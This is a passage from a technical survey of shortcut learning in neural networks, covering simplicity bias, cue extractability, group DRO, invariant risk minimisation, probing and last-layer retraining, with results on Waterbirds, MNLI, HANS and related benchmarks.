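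AlexNet and ResNet-50 both favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. Before training, when the weights were random, colour was also the easiest property to recover and texture the hardest. Networks trained on ImageNet favour texture over shape, so the preference evidently depends on the images as well as the architecture.

In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen made the easy cue less reliable than the hard one. They gave a small network 32 binary inputs. Half carried the easy cue, which a single linear layer can compute. The other half carried the hard cue, which was based on XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is on) and needs at least one more layer. The hard cue matched the label in 90% of examples, and they varied how often the easy cue did.

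When the easy cue was uninformative, the network learned the hard cue, so it had enough data and capacity to do so. When the easy cue matched the label in 80% of examples and the hard cue in 90%, the network relied on the easy cue. In the background section's numerical example, which used the same percentages, the best predictor always followed the 90% cue, so the statistics of the training data can't explain why the network followed the 80% cue.

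This experiment also gives some support to the strongest of the three claims, that a network lacks the intended information. A classifier could reliably recover the hard cue from the last hidden layer only when the network used that cue, and non-linear classifiers did little better. But the network was tiny and learned from 256 examples without pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about models like BERT.

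### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. Researchers often cite it to explain why large networks generalise well. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue that it also explains why networks learn shortcuts.

"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" measures a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the cue allows. A linear cue needs one piece, because a single threshold separates the two classes. In a "5-slab" cue, the classes alternate across five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

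One of their datasets has a linear cue and 49 5-slab cues, each of which predicts the label perfectly. To find out which cues a network used, they shuffled a cue's values among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the linear cue reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 other cues had no effect. A wider network trained with 249 complex cues and one linear cue behaved the same way.

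They found the same pattern with images. Each picture showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, classified the pictures perfectly by the digit, and shuffling the photographs did not affect their results. GoogLeNet scored 95.4% at telling the cars from the trucks when it had only the photographs, so the photographs weren't too hard to learn.

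Simplicity bias can reduce even in-distribution accuracy. In another dataset, a network could reach at most 95% accuracy using the linear cue, but 100% using any one of several 7-slab cues. Networks trained on all the cues scored about 95% and fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the linear one. The same networks scored 100% when trained without the linear cue. When the linear cue was present, neither a broad search over training settings nor averaging several networks made them use the 7-slab cues.

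Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result. Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of *k* units and *d* inputs, of which one is a linear cue, one is a 3-slab cue and the rest are noise. With high probability, training leaves the weights on the two cues at roughly

$$|w_{\text{linear}}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{\text{slab}}| = O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right)$$

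The linear cue dominates more as the number of inputs grows. The weight on the 3-slab cue stays close to its random starting value, even though a classifier that used both cues would be harder to fool.

It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations used semi-synthetic datasets because features are easier to define there. Nobody knows how many pieces a boundary based on grass or on the shape of a cow would need, so Shah and colleagues present the idea that spurious cues are the simple ones as a hypothesis. Networks also don't always rely entirely on a simple cue. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on coloured digits did somewhat better on the test than a rule based on colour alone would have.

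### Which cues a pretrained model finds easy

Pretraining changes which cues a network can easily extract. Small classifiers can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, yet after fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT treats "the judge followed the lawyer" as implied by "the lawyer followed the judge". To explain this, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) propose in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that a model's choice of cue depends on how easily it can extract the intended cue compared with the spurious one.

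Their measure is minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send someone the labels of a dataset when both sides already have the inputs. The sender transmits the labels in blocks and, after each block, trains a classifier on everything sent so far to help encode the next. A cue that the classifier picks up quickly therefore costs few bits. The relative extractability of the intended cue is

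$$\frac{\text{MDL}(\text{spurious cue})}{\text{MDL}(\text{intended cue})}$$

and a value above 1 means that the intended cue is the easier one.

In the training data, most examples had both cues or neither. The researchers then added counterexamples, which had only the spurious cue, and recorded how many a model needed to learn the intended rule. They began with sequences of ten numbers, in which the spurious cue was the presence of a 2. When the intended cue was the presence of a 1, counterexamples making up 0.1% of the data were enough. When the intended cue was that the first and last numbers matched, which had a relative extractability of about 0.001, the network still failed when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

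Lovering and colleagues repeated the test with 20 datasets of English sentences that a model had to classify as grammatical or not. In one, the intended cue was agreement between verb and subject, and the spurious cue was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both cues. Changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the spurious cue.

The easier the intended cue was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation between ease of extraction and counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended cue was clearly the easier one, models could learn the right rule without any counterexamples.

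The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that extractability is the cause. Their measure is also quite close to the outcome it predicts, because they obtained it by training the whole model to detect each cue separately. Part of the finding is therefore that a cue learned quickly on its own is also learned quickly alongside another. A developer could still use the measure before fine-tuning to see which shortcuts a model is likely to learn. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the measure to GPT-2 models trained with rewards instead of labels and finds a similar bias toward more extractable cues.

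More pretraining can make a model more likely to rely on the intended cue. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained twelve RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They built 20 classification tasks, each pairing a grammatical cue with a surface cue. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the". Each test sentence has only one of these features.

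Most of the models could learn either kind of cue when it was the only one that predicted the label. But when both did, the twelve smaller-scale models mostly followed the surface cue. Only RoBERTa-base often followed the grammatical one, and even that model chose the surface cue much of the time. The models also differed in how many counterexamples it took to change their behaviour:

| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which the grammatical rule began to win |
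|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Close to zero |

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model learns to represent grammatical cues long before it learns to prefer them. This is good evidence that a model can rely on a shortcut even when it also represents the grammatical cue. The comparison between 1 billion and 30 billion words of training data is less controlled than the others, because the 30-billion-word model, RoBERTa-base, also trained on more kinds of text. The preference also varied by cue, with most models ignoring sentence length even without counterexamples but relying heavily on whether a sentence was in title case.

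Experiments from 2026 extended such contests to 37 properties of text, mostly using Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. The researchers fine-tuned the model to separate, say, Spanish texts containing code from English texts without code, and then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. It had learned to classify by language. They ran 1,326 of these contests and gave each property a number, its feature strength, so that the difference between two strengths predicts the result:

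$$\text{average log-odds in favour of A over B} \approx s_A - s_B$$

Each property can be given a strength, much like a chess player's rating. When the researchers left out a pair of properties and estimated the strengths from the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted which property would win in the omitted pair 92.4% of the time. Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest properties, while whether a text was false, harmful or flattering was among the weakest. A simple ranking explains most of the outcomes, but in some pairs the winner changed when the researchers reversed which values went together. The work is exploratory, and an AI system ran most of the experiments with only light checking of its code.

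### Predictive cues that people cannot see

A person could name all these cues. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs also contain predictive cues that people can't perceive. They call these non-robust features because a tiny change to the pixels can reverse them.

In one experiment, researchers slightly altered each photograph in a training set until a trained network assigned it to a different category. They then relabelled the photograph with that category, so a picture that still looked exactly like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures, nearly all of which would look mislabelled to a person, and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the new network scored about 63%, compared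 with 10% for guessing.

If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new network could not have learned anything useful about normal photographs, so the brittle patterns must predict the category in real images too. This doesn't show whether they are spurious. They still predict the category on held-out data from the same source, and they count as shortcuts only because people don't regard them as part of what makes something a cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness in only one kind of training, and proposes measuring it across several.

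### Why a perfect cue can lose

In the background section's example, the network favored the spurious cue because it detected the intended cue imperfectly. A network can also make errors when the intended cue is perfect.

Let the label *y* be +1 or −1. The intended cue has the value *y* and the spurious cue has the value 2*y*, so both always match the label in training. The spurious cue is simply larger, as a background might be if it fills more of a photograph than the animal does. A linear classifier gives the cues weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and its margin on an example is *y* times its score. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent with the usual loss tends towards the direction of the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1:

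$$\min\; w_1^2 + w_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_1 + 2w_2 \ge 1$$

The solution is (1/5, 2/5). If the spurious cue flips on a new example with the label +1, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{5} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{5} \times (-2) = -\tfrac{3}{5}$$

and the classifier gets it wrong, although the intended cue was present and correct. More generally, if the cues have sizes *a* and *b*, the score after a flip is (*a*² − *b*²)/(*a*² + *b*²), which is negative whenever the spurious cue is larger.

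This calculation explains why a large cue receives too much weight, but not why a network would ignore another cue altogether, as in the experiments of Shah and colleagues. The classifier with the largest margin on their data would have used the complex cues as well. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) offers an explanation based on the speed of learning. With the standard loss for two classes, the pull of an example on the weights is proportional to

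$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

where *m* is its current margin. The value is 0.5 at the start, when the margin is zero, and about 0.007 when the margin reaches 5. If a network learns one cue quickly and uses it to reach that margin, its examples pull about 75 times less strongly than before. Little is then left to teach the network a slower cue.

The paper illustrates this with a network of 500 hidden units that classifies points on a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the two classes, and the network learns to use both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone separates the classes, the network ignores the vertical one. It still did so with longer training, other network designs and several common forms of regularisation.

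So far, no training example has contradicted the spurious cue. If we add a counterexample to the training data in the margin example, the smallest suitable weights become (1, 0), and the shortcut disappears. Real datasets contain many counterexamples, as MNLI does for word overlap, yet models trained on them still learn shortcuts. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) give two reasons in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

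A large model can memorise the counterexamples to a spurious cue and keep using the cue elsewhere. Suppose each counterexample also contains an incidental detail of size 10 that occurs in no other example. The classifier can correct these exceptions by putting a small weight on each detail. With ten counterexamples, the smallest suitable weights are about 0.39 on the intended cue and 0.30 on the spurious one. Every training example then has a margin of 1, but a new example with a flipped spurious cue is misclassified. The intended cue contributes 0.39 to its score and the spurious cue contributes −0.61, for a total of about −0.21.

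In this example, once there are 19 counterexamples, using the intended cue becomes easier than memorising enough of the exceptions to keep the shortcut, no matter how many ordinary examples there are. Similarly, in the feature-strength experiments, the number of counterexamples mattered, but not their share of the data.

The other reason is that gradient descent may take a long time to remove a shortcut. Suppose there are no details to memorise and the spurious cue matches the label in 90% of examples. For a loss that falls exponentially with the margin, the best weight on the spurious cue is ln(9)/4, or about 0.55, whatever the weight on the intended cue. The classifier gets examples with a mismatched spurious cue right only once the intended weight exceeds twice that value, about 1.10. If the cue matches in 99% of examples, the threshold rises to 2.30. This may help explain why Tu and colleagues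 saw BERT's HANS accuracy keep rising after its MNLI accuracy had levelled off.

### Waterbirds and group DRO

If a shortcut persists because the training data contain few counterexamples, giving those counterexamples more weight should weaken it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) tests this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO).

One of its datasets, Waterbirds, has become a standard test. The researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Bird and background together define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among them. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on similar data but 0% on waterbirds over land.

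Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimises the average loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of training examples in group *g*. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high.

Group DRO on its own did little for large networks. They fit every training example, so the loss was close to zero in all the groups and there was little to improve in the worst one. The memorising classifier in the margin example likewise has a margin of 1 on all its training examples, including the exceptions. Group DRO worked when the researchers also kept the network from fitting the training data so closely, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. Worst-group accuracy then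 rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and a language task.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compared group DRO with standard training on BERT. The table gives percentage accuracies averaged over five runs. The harder test is an out-of-distribution set for the first three datasets and the minority examples for the other two.

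| Training data | Ordinary test, standard | Ordinary test, group DRO | Harder test, standard | Harder test, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.9 | 84.3 | 62.4 | 72.5 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 88.4 | 87.5 | 55.9 | 64.1 |
| QQP (question pairs) | 90.2 | 89.5 | 33.8 | 52.9 |
| CivilComments | 85.2 | 82.1 | 63.5 | 69.5 |
| FDCL18 (abusive tweets) | 81.3 | 76.2 | 35.6 | 57.3 |

The network and training examples were the same in each comparison, so the improvements support the view that a scarcity of counterexamples contributes to shortcut learning. But a gap of more than 11 points remained on every dataset, so scarcity isn't the whole explanation. Group DRO did not help on Amazon reviews, where there is no known shortcut.

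Group DRO also requires someone to identify the shortcut and sort the training examples accordingly. Korakakis and colleagues avoid this by treating the examples that a very small model gets wrong as the minority. Their method blends the internal representations of these examples into those of majority examples with the same label. It scored 75.6% on the harder MNLI test, three points more than group DRO.

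### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) takes a different approach, using the fact that a spurious correlation is often stronger in some places than in others. Arjovsky and colleagues designed it for training data from several sources, which they call environments. The model must find a representation Φ of the input for which one and the same classifier *w* is the best possible in every environment:

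$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\tilde{w}} R^e(\tilde{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

*R*<sup>e</sup> is the average loss in environment *e*. The coloured digits show why this should remove a shortcut. Colour matched the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of the other. Its best log-odds are ln 9 (about 2.20) in the first set and ln 4 (about 1.39) in the second, so no single weight suits both. The digit matched the label 75% of the time in both sets, so its best log-odds are ln 3 (about 1.10) in each.

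The exact problem is too hard to solve when the model is a neural network, so researchers add a penalty to the loss instead. The penalty is large when scaling all the model's outputs up or down would improve its predictions in one of the environments. On the coloured digits, IRM scored 66.9% on the test set with reversed colours, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training.

Later results were mixed. Koh and colleagues found no consistent advantage on WILDS. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports that earlier researchers saw little benefit from using MNLI's genres as environments, but more from building environments that differed in a known bias.

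The 2026 study added three kinds of shortcut to each of three text datasets. In one, a word associated with the label appeared throughout the text and matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. The researchers reversed this correlation at test time. On book reviews, ordinary training then scored 11.7% and IRM 67.2%. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 7 to 58 points, but lost 2 to 12 points on in-distribution data.

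The researchers then tested a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. They chose ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, and resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. When the pattern was reversed at test time, accuracy averaged 43% after ordinary training and 79% with IRM.

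These results fit the theory well, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew the shortcut and made its strength differ between the environments. When the strength is the same in both, IRM cannot distinguish the shortcut from a stable feature. They also kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a linear layer on top, much as in last-layer retraining. If all the parameters were trained, the network might memorise the training data and so satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut. Group DRO has the same weakness.

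IRM also helped less when the spurious cue had meaning of its own. The researchers inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. A misleading name lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 18.6 points. A strong IRM penalty reduced that drop to 4.9 points, but overall test accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. A weaker penalty raised overall accuracy slightly, to 74.5%, but most of the reliance on the names remained.

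### Generative classifiers

Generative classifiers, which matched the human shape bias on cue-conflict images, choose the label that best accounts for the input, allowing for how common each label is:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

Li, Kumar and Pathak argued in 2025 that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. The idea fits the account of gradient starvation, because once one cue separates the classes, an ordinary (discriminative) classifier has little left to learn, while a generative one still has other cues to learn.

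Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, object that most of the evidence came from images, often from comparisons between models that also differed in other ways. They trained a generative and a discriminative network of almost equal size (18,440 and 17,410 parameters) on artificial data in which a spurious cue matched the label 90% of the time. The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy, and the gap widened as they added irrelevant inputs. A comparison of two small transformers gave the same result.

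They also rewrote film reviews so that positive ones were mostly in youthful slang and negative ones mostly in Shakespearean English. With a 90% correlation between style and sentiment, BERT and a generative version of GPT-2 were both about 90% accurate overall. On the worst combination of style and sentiment, BERT's accuracy was about 27% and GPT-2's was close to zero. On CivilComments, the pretrained models' worst-group accuracy was 44.8% for BERT and 32.8% for GPT-2.

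These results refute the general claim that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts, but they are weaker evidence that the generative approach itself makes shortcuts worse. In the artificial data, the spurious cue has two peaks for each label, one for the 90% of examples where it matches the label and one for the rest. The generative networks model each input with a single bell curve, which can't represent two peaks, so a poor fit may account for part of their disadvantage. The text comparisons are between BERT and GPT-2, which differ in design and pretraining. Each comparison used a single random seed, though scores on HANS have varied by tens of points between seeds.

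The way a model produces its answer may also matter. Kasa and colleagues trained a third kind of model, a GPT-2 that predicts every word of a comment and then the label. It can classify with one ordinary prediction instead of comparing how probable the whole text is under each label. Its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 40.6%, between those of the generative GPT-2 and BERT. A medium-sized version trained from scratch scored 52.9%, higher than the generative model (27.1%) and BERT (43.3%) at that size.

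## Inside the network: probes and retrained classifiers

A model that fails on HANS or Waterbirds may lack the information it needs, or it may have that information but give more weight to a shortcut. Its answers alone don't show which, so researchers look inside the network, either by reading information from its activations or by changing one part and seeing how its answers change.

### What a probe can show

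A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while leaving the network unchanged. To find out whether BERT encodes parts of speech, for example, they record its activations for many words and train a linear classifier to predict each word's part of speech. If the probe does much better on new words than always guessing the most common label would, the activations contain part-of-speech information in a form that a linear classifier can extract.

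The main weakness of probing is that a network may not use the information a probe finds in it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites two earlier findings. Hewitt and Liang showed that, under certain conditions, a probe can beat chance even on linguistically meaningless labels. Ravichander and colleagues showed that models encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require. A successful probe is therefore good evidence that a network contains some information, but weak evidence about why the network gives its answers. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the network may encode it nonlinearly.

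### Removing information

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a property by removing it. Elazar and colleagues train a linear probe for the property and delete the direction it relies on. If the probe's weights form a vector *w*, the activation *h* becomes

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

which has no component along *w*. Another probe may still find the property along a different direction, so they repeat the step until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then pass the edited activations to the rest of the network and measure how much worse it does at its task.

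Deleting any direction can hurt the model's performance, so as a control they also delete the same number of random directions. A deleted direction may also carry information other than the property, so they add the correct labels for the property back to the activations, retrain the final step and check whether accuracy recovers.

The table shows their results for BERT's predictions of words, in per cent. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

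| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place...) | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
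| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can easily find where phrases start and end, yet removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT doesn't use it at this point in the network. But the input in this test included the words BERT was predicting, which made the task unusually easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in pretraining, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Removing random information lowered accuracy slightly less, so BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries.

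The result for grammatical relations is also hard to interpret, because the procedure deleted 738 directions and BERT has only 768 activations per word at each layer, so little information of any kind remained. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table. For two of them, the original method did less damage than random removal.

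The researchers also tried mean projection, which needs only one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. Removing grammatical relations this way lowered BERT's word accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random removal. For detailed parts of speech, the figures were 65.4% and 93.9%. BERT seems to use this grammatical information, but its accuracy depends on it far less than the original figures suggest.

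Even with a precise method, an unchanged score doesn't rule out that the network uses a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the network may hold a second copy of the information or compute the same answer in another way.

### Refitting the last layer

For shortcuts, researchers have a more direct test. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the network's features for each label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replace only this layer:

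1. They train a network in the ordinary way on data with a spurious correlation.
2. They freeze the network and discard its last layer.
3. They fit a new last layer on a small held-out set with equally many examples from every group, so that the spurious cue no longer predicts the label.
4. They compare worst-group accuracy before and after.

The features stay the same, so the new layer can use only information that a linear classifier could already read from them. Unlike an ordinary probe, retraining the layer also produces a working classifier, which shows whether that information is good enough for the task.

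The two-cue example from the background section shows how refitting on balanced data can help. In that example, the spurious cue had a weight of ln 9 and the intended cue had a weight of ln 4, so the predictor followed the spurious cue when the two disagreed. In balanced data, the spurious cue matches the label half the time, so its best weight is ln(0.5/0.5), or zero. The refitted predictor uses only the intended cue and is 80% accurate in every group. On data like the original training set, refitting lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%.

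The Waterbirds network seems to combine cues roughly by adding them, since its score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Kirichenko and colleagues built their own copy of the dataset, on which the network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy rose to 93.7%, almost as high as that of a network trained only on birds against grey (95.5%).

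They then refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and of BERT on two text datasets. In CelebA, one of the image datasets, the network classifies photographs of celebrities as blond or not blond. Blond men make up only 1% of the training data, so gender is a spurious cue for hair color. In MNLI, one of the text datasets, negation is a spurious cue because about three quarters of the training hypotheses with words like "no" or "never" are contradictions.

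| Dataset | Spurious cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Worst group, group DRO | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MNLI | Negation | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | Mention of a group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

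Refitting one layer worked about as well as group DRO, which trains the whole network. On these datasets, much of the information needed to classify the worst group was already in the features but had too little weight. The gains were smaller for text, and on MNLI the refitted model still misclassified a quarter of the worst group.

Refitting worked less well when the balanced examples came from the network's own training data, with worst-group accuracy reaching only 80.7% on CelebA. When the researchers instead kept the minority examples out of the network's training and used them only to fit the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 21.7% to 89.0%. Memorisation would explain this difference, because a network's features for the few minority examples it has memorised are a poor guide to its features for new ones.

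### Where the information comes from

Kirichenko and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds. When they refitted only its last layer, without training the other layers on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.7%. Most of the features needed to classify the birds therefore came from pretraining, so the Waterbirds result is weak evidence about what networks learn from biased data.

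CelebA is better evidence than Waterbirds. A network trained from scratch on CelebA rose from 39.8% to 85.0% after refitting, so it had learned useful features for hair colour from the biased photographs themselves. A network trained from scratch on Waterbirds rose from 6.9% to only 53.9%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training pictures, probably too few for a network to learn to recognise birds well.

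In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) refitted the last layer of BERT on MNLI before and after fine-tuning. Worst-group accuracy rose from 37.4%, not much better than guessing among three labels, to 73.8% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also made the negation cue easier to decode, raising the corresponding score from 69.9% to 83.6%. BERT therefore learned more about both the intended task and the shortcut from the same examples.

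Izmailov and colleagues also refitted networks trained with group DRO. The results below are worst-group accuracies in per cent, with early stopping for group DRO.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Ordinary training, refitted | Group DRO, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 90.7 | 91.1 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 90.6 | 89.4 | 91.1 |
| MNLI | 67.5 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 73.3 |

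Group DRO far outperformed ordinary training on the image datasets, but no longer did so once the last layer of both networks was refitted. Its features are hardly better than those from ordinary training, so its advantage must come mostly from how the last layer weights them.

The choice of pretrained network made much more difference. ConvNeXt Large, an image network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds after refitting, and DeBERTa-large reached 84.8% on MNLI. On most image datasets, the networks that did best on ordinary test data also had the best features for the worst group. Stronger penalties on large weights and longer training had little effect on feature quality, even where longer training made the original last layer rely more on the shortcut.

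### Limits of refitting

Refitting the last layer requires someone to know the shortcut and collect examples where it fails. It also doesn't remove the shortcut from the network. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) notes that the spurious cue remains just as readable from the features, and that refitting changes only how much the cue contributes to the answer. If a developer later fitted another last layer on biased data, the model could rely on the shortcut again.

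Some information may also be lost before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) fitted the new classifier to features selected from all layers and reported significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. This agrees with the finding that shape becomes harder to read in the later layers of texture-biased networks.

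Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit for shape. Refitting only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on repainted photographs raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. The refitted network also lost 11 points of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its features evidently contained some shape information that the original last layer underused, but not enough, or not in a suitable form, to classify images mainly by shape.

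Refitting helped little with the chest drain problem described in the section on medicine. Izmailov and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs, and most of the X-rays with the condition showed a drain. They measured the AUC separately for patients with and without a drain, and refitting raised the lower of the two only from 0.688 to 0.716. They suggest that the network had already weighted its features about as well as it could, in which case further improvement would require better features.

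### Inside the 100 BERT runs

The 100 fine-tuned BERT models of McCoy, Min and Linzen had almost the same accuracy on MNLI but very different accuracy on HANS. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for the difference in the models' weights. They mixed the weights of two models, θ_A and θ_B, in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture on held-out MNLI examples. The barrier between two models is

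$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \left[ L(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha) L(\theta_B) \right]$$

A barrier near zero means the mixtures work about as well as the original two models, so the originals lie in the same region of low loss. Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network always end up in the same region. Juneja and colleagues grouped the BERT models by a stricter measure, the largest barrier on any part of the line, and found two clusters.

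| Cluster | Models | MNLI accuracy | Accuracy where word overlap is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 88 | 84.4% | 30.1% |
| Smaller | 12 | 83.9% | 9.6% |

The smaller cluster did better on sentences where the constituent rule gives the wrong answer. Juneja and colleagues infer that its models treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while the larger cluster's models use grammatical structure. Using structure did not make the larger cluster reliable, because its models wrongly applied the constituent rule more often, and 30% is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

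The clusters explain only part of the variation on HANS. All 12 models in the smaller cluster scored at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average, but eight or nine models in the larger cluster would also score that low if its scores are roughly normally distributed. The regions are also separate only along straight lines, since Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between them with nearly constant loss.

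Further training didn't usually move a model to the other region. Among models trained on the Quora question pairs, those near the edge of a cluster could drift into the other, while those near the centre moved further in. RoBERTa models, which are pretrained for longer and do better on HANS, showed no clear clusters, so longer pretraining may make the outcome depend less on chance.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layer at which the models diverge. From the 100 runs, they took the ten that did best and the ten that did worst on the word-overlap part of HANS. They then joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, without retraining. If the second model can use the first model's activations, the combined model should still do well on MNLI.

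Swapping early layers between runs barely affected accuracy. When the swap came after about three quarters of BERT's 12 layers, combining a good run with a bad one greatly reduced accuracy, while combining two good runs or two bad ones did not. Brown and colleagues conclude that all the runs build similar, useful features and differ in strategy only in their last few layers.

This result fits the idea that the networks from the bad runs encoded the relevant information but didn't use it, though it doesn't prove that idea. All the runs started from the same pretrained network, and fine-tuning may have left the early layers mostly unchanged. The drop shows only that the late layers are incompatible. Fitting a probe for subject and object at each layer of the good and bad runs would test the idea more directly.

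### The angle between label and shortcut

A shortcut that a probe can read may still have little influence on the answer. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a way to tell when it does. At each layer, one linear probe predicts the task label and another predicts the shortcut. If their weight vectors are *w*_c and *w*_s, the overlap is

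$$\frac{|w_c \cdot w_s|}{\lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert w_s \rVert}$$

This value is 0 when the two directions are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. The hypothesis is that a shortcut does harm when its direction lines up with the label's direction in the deeper layers.

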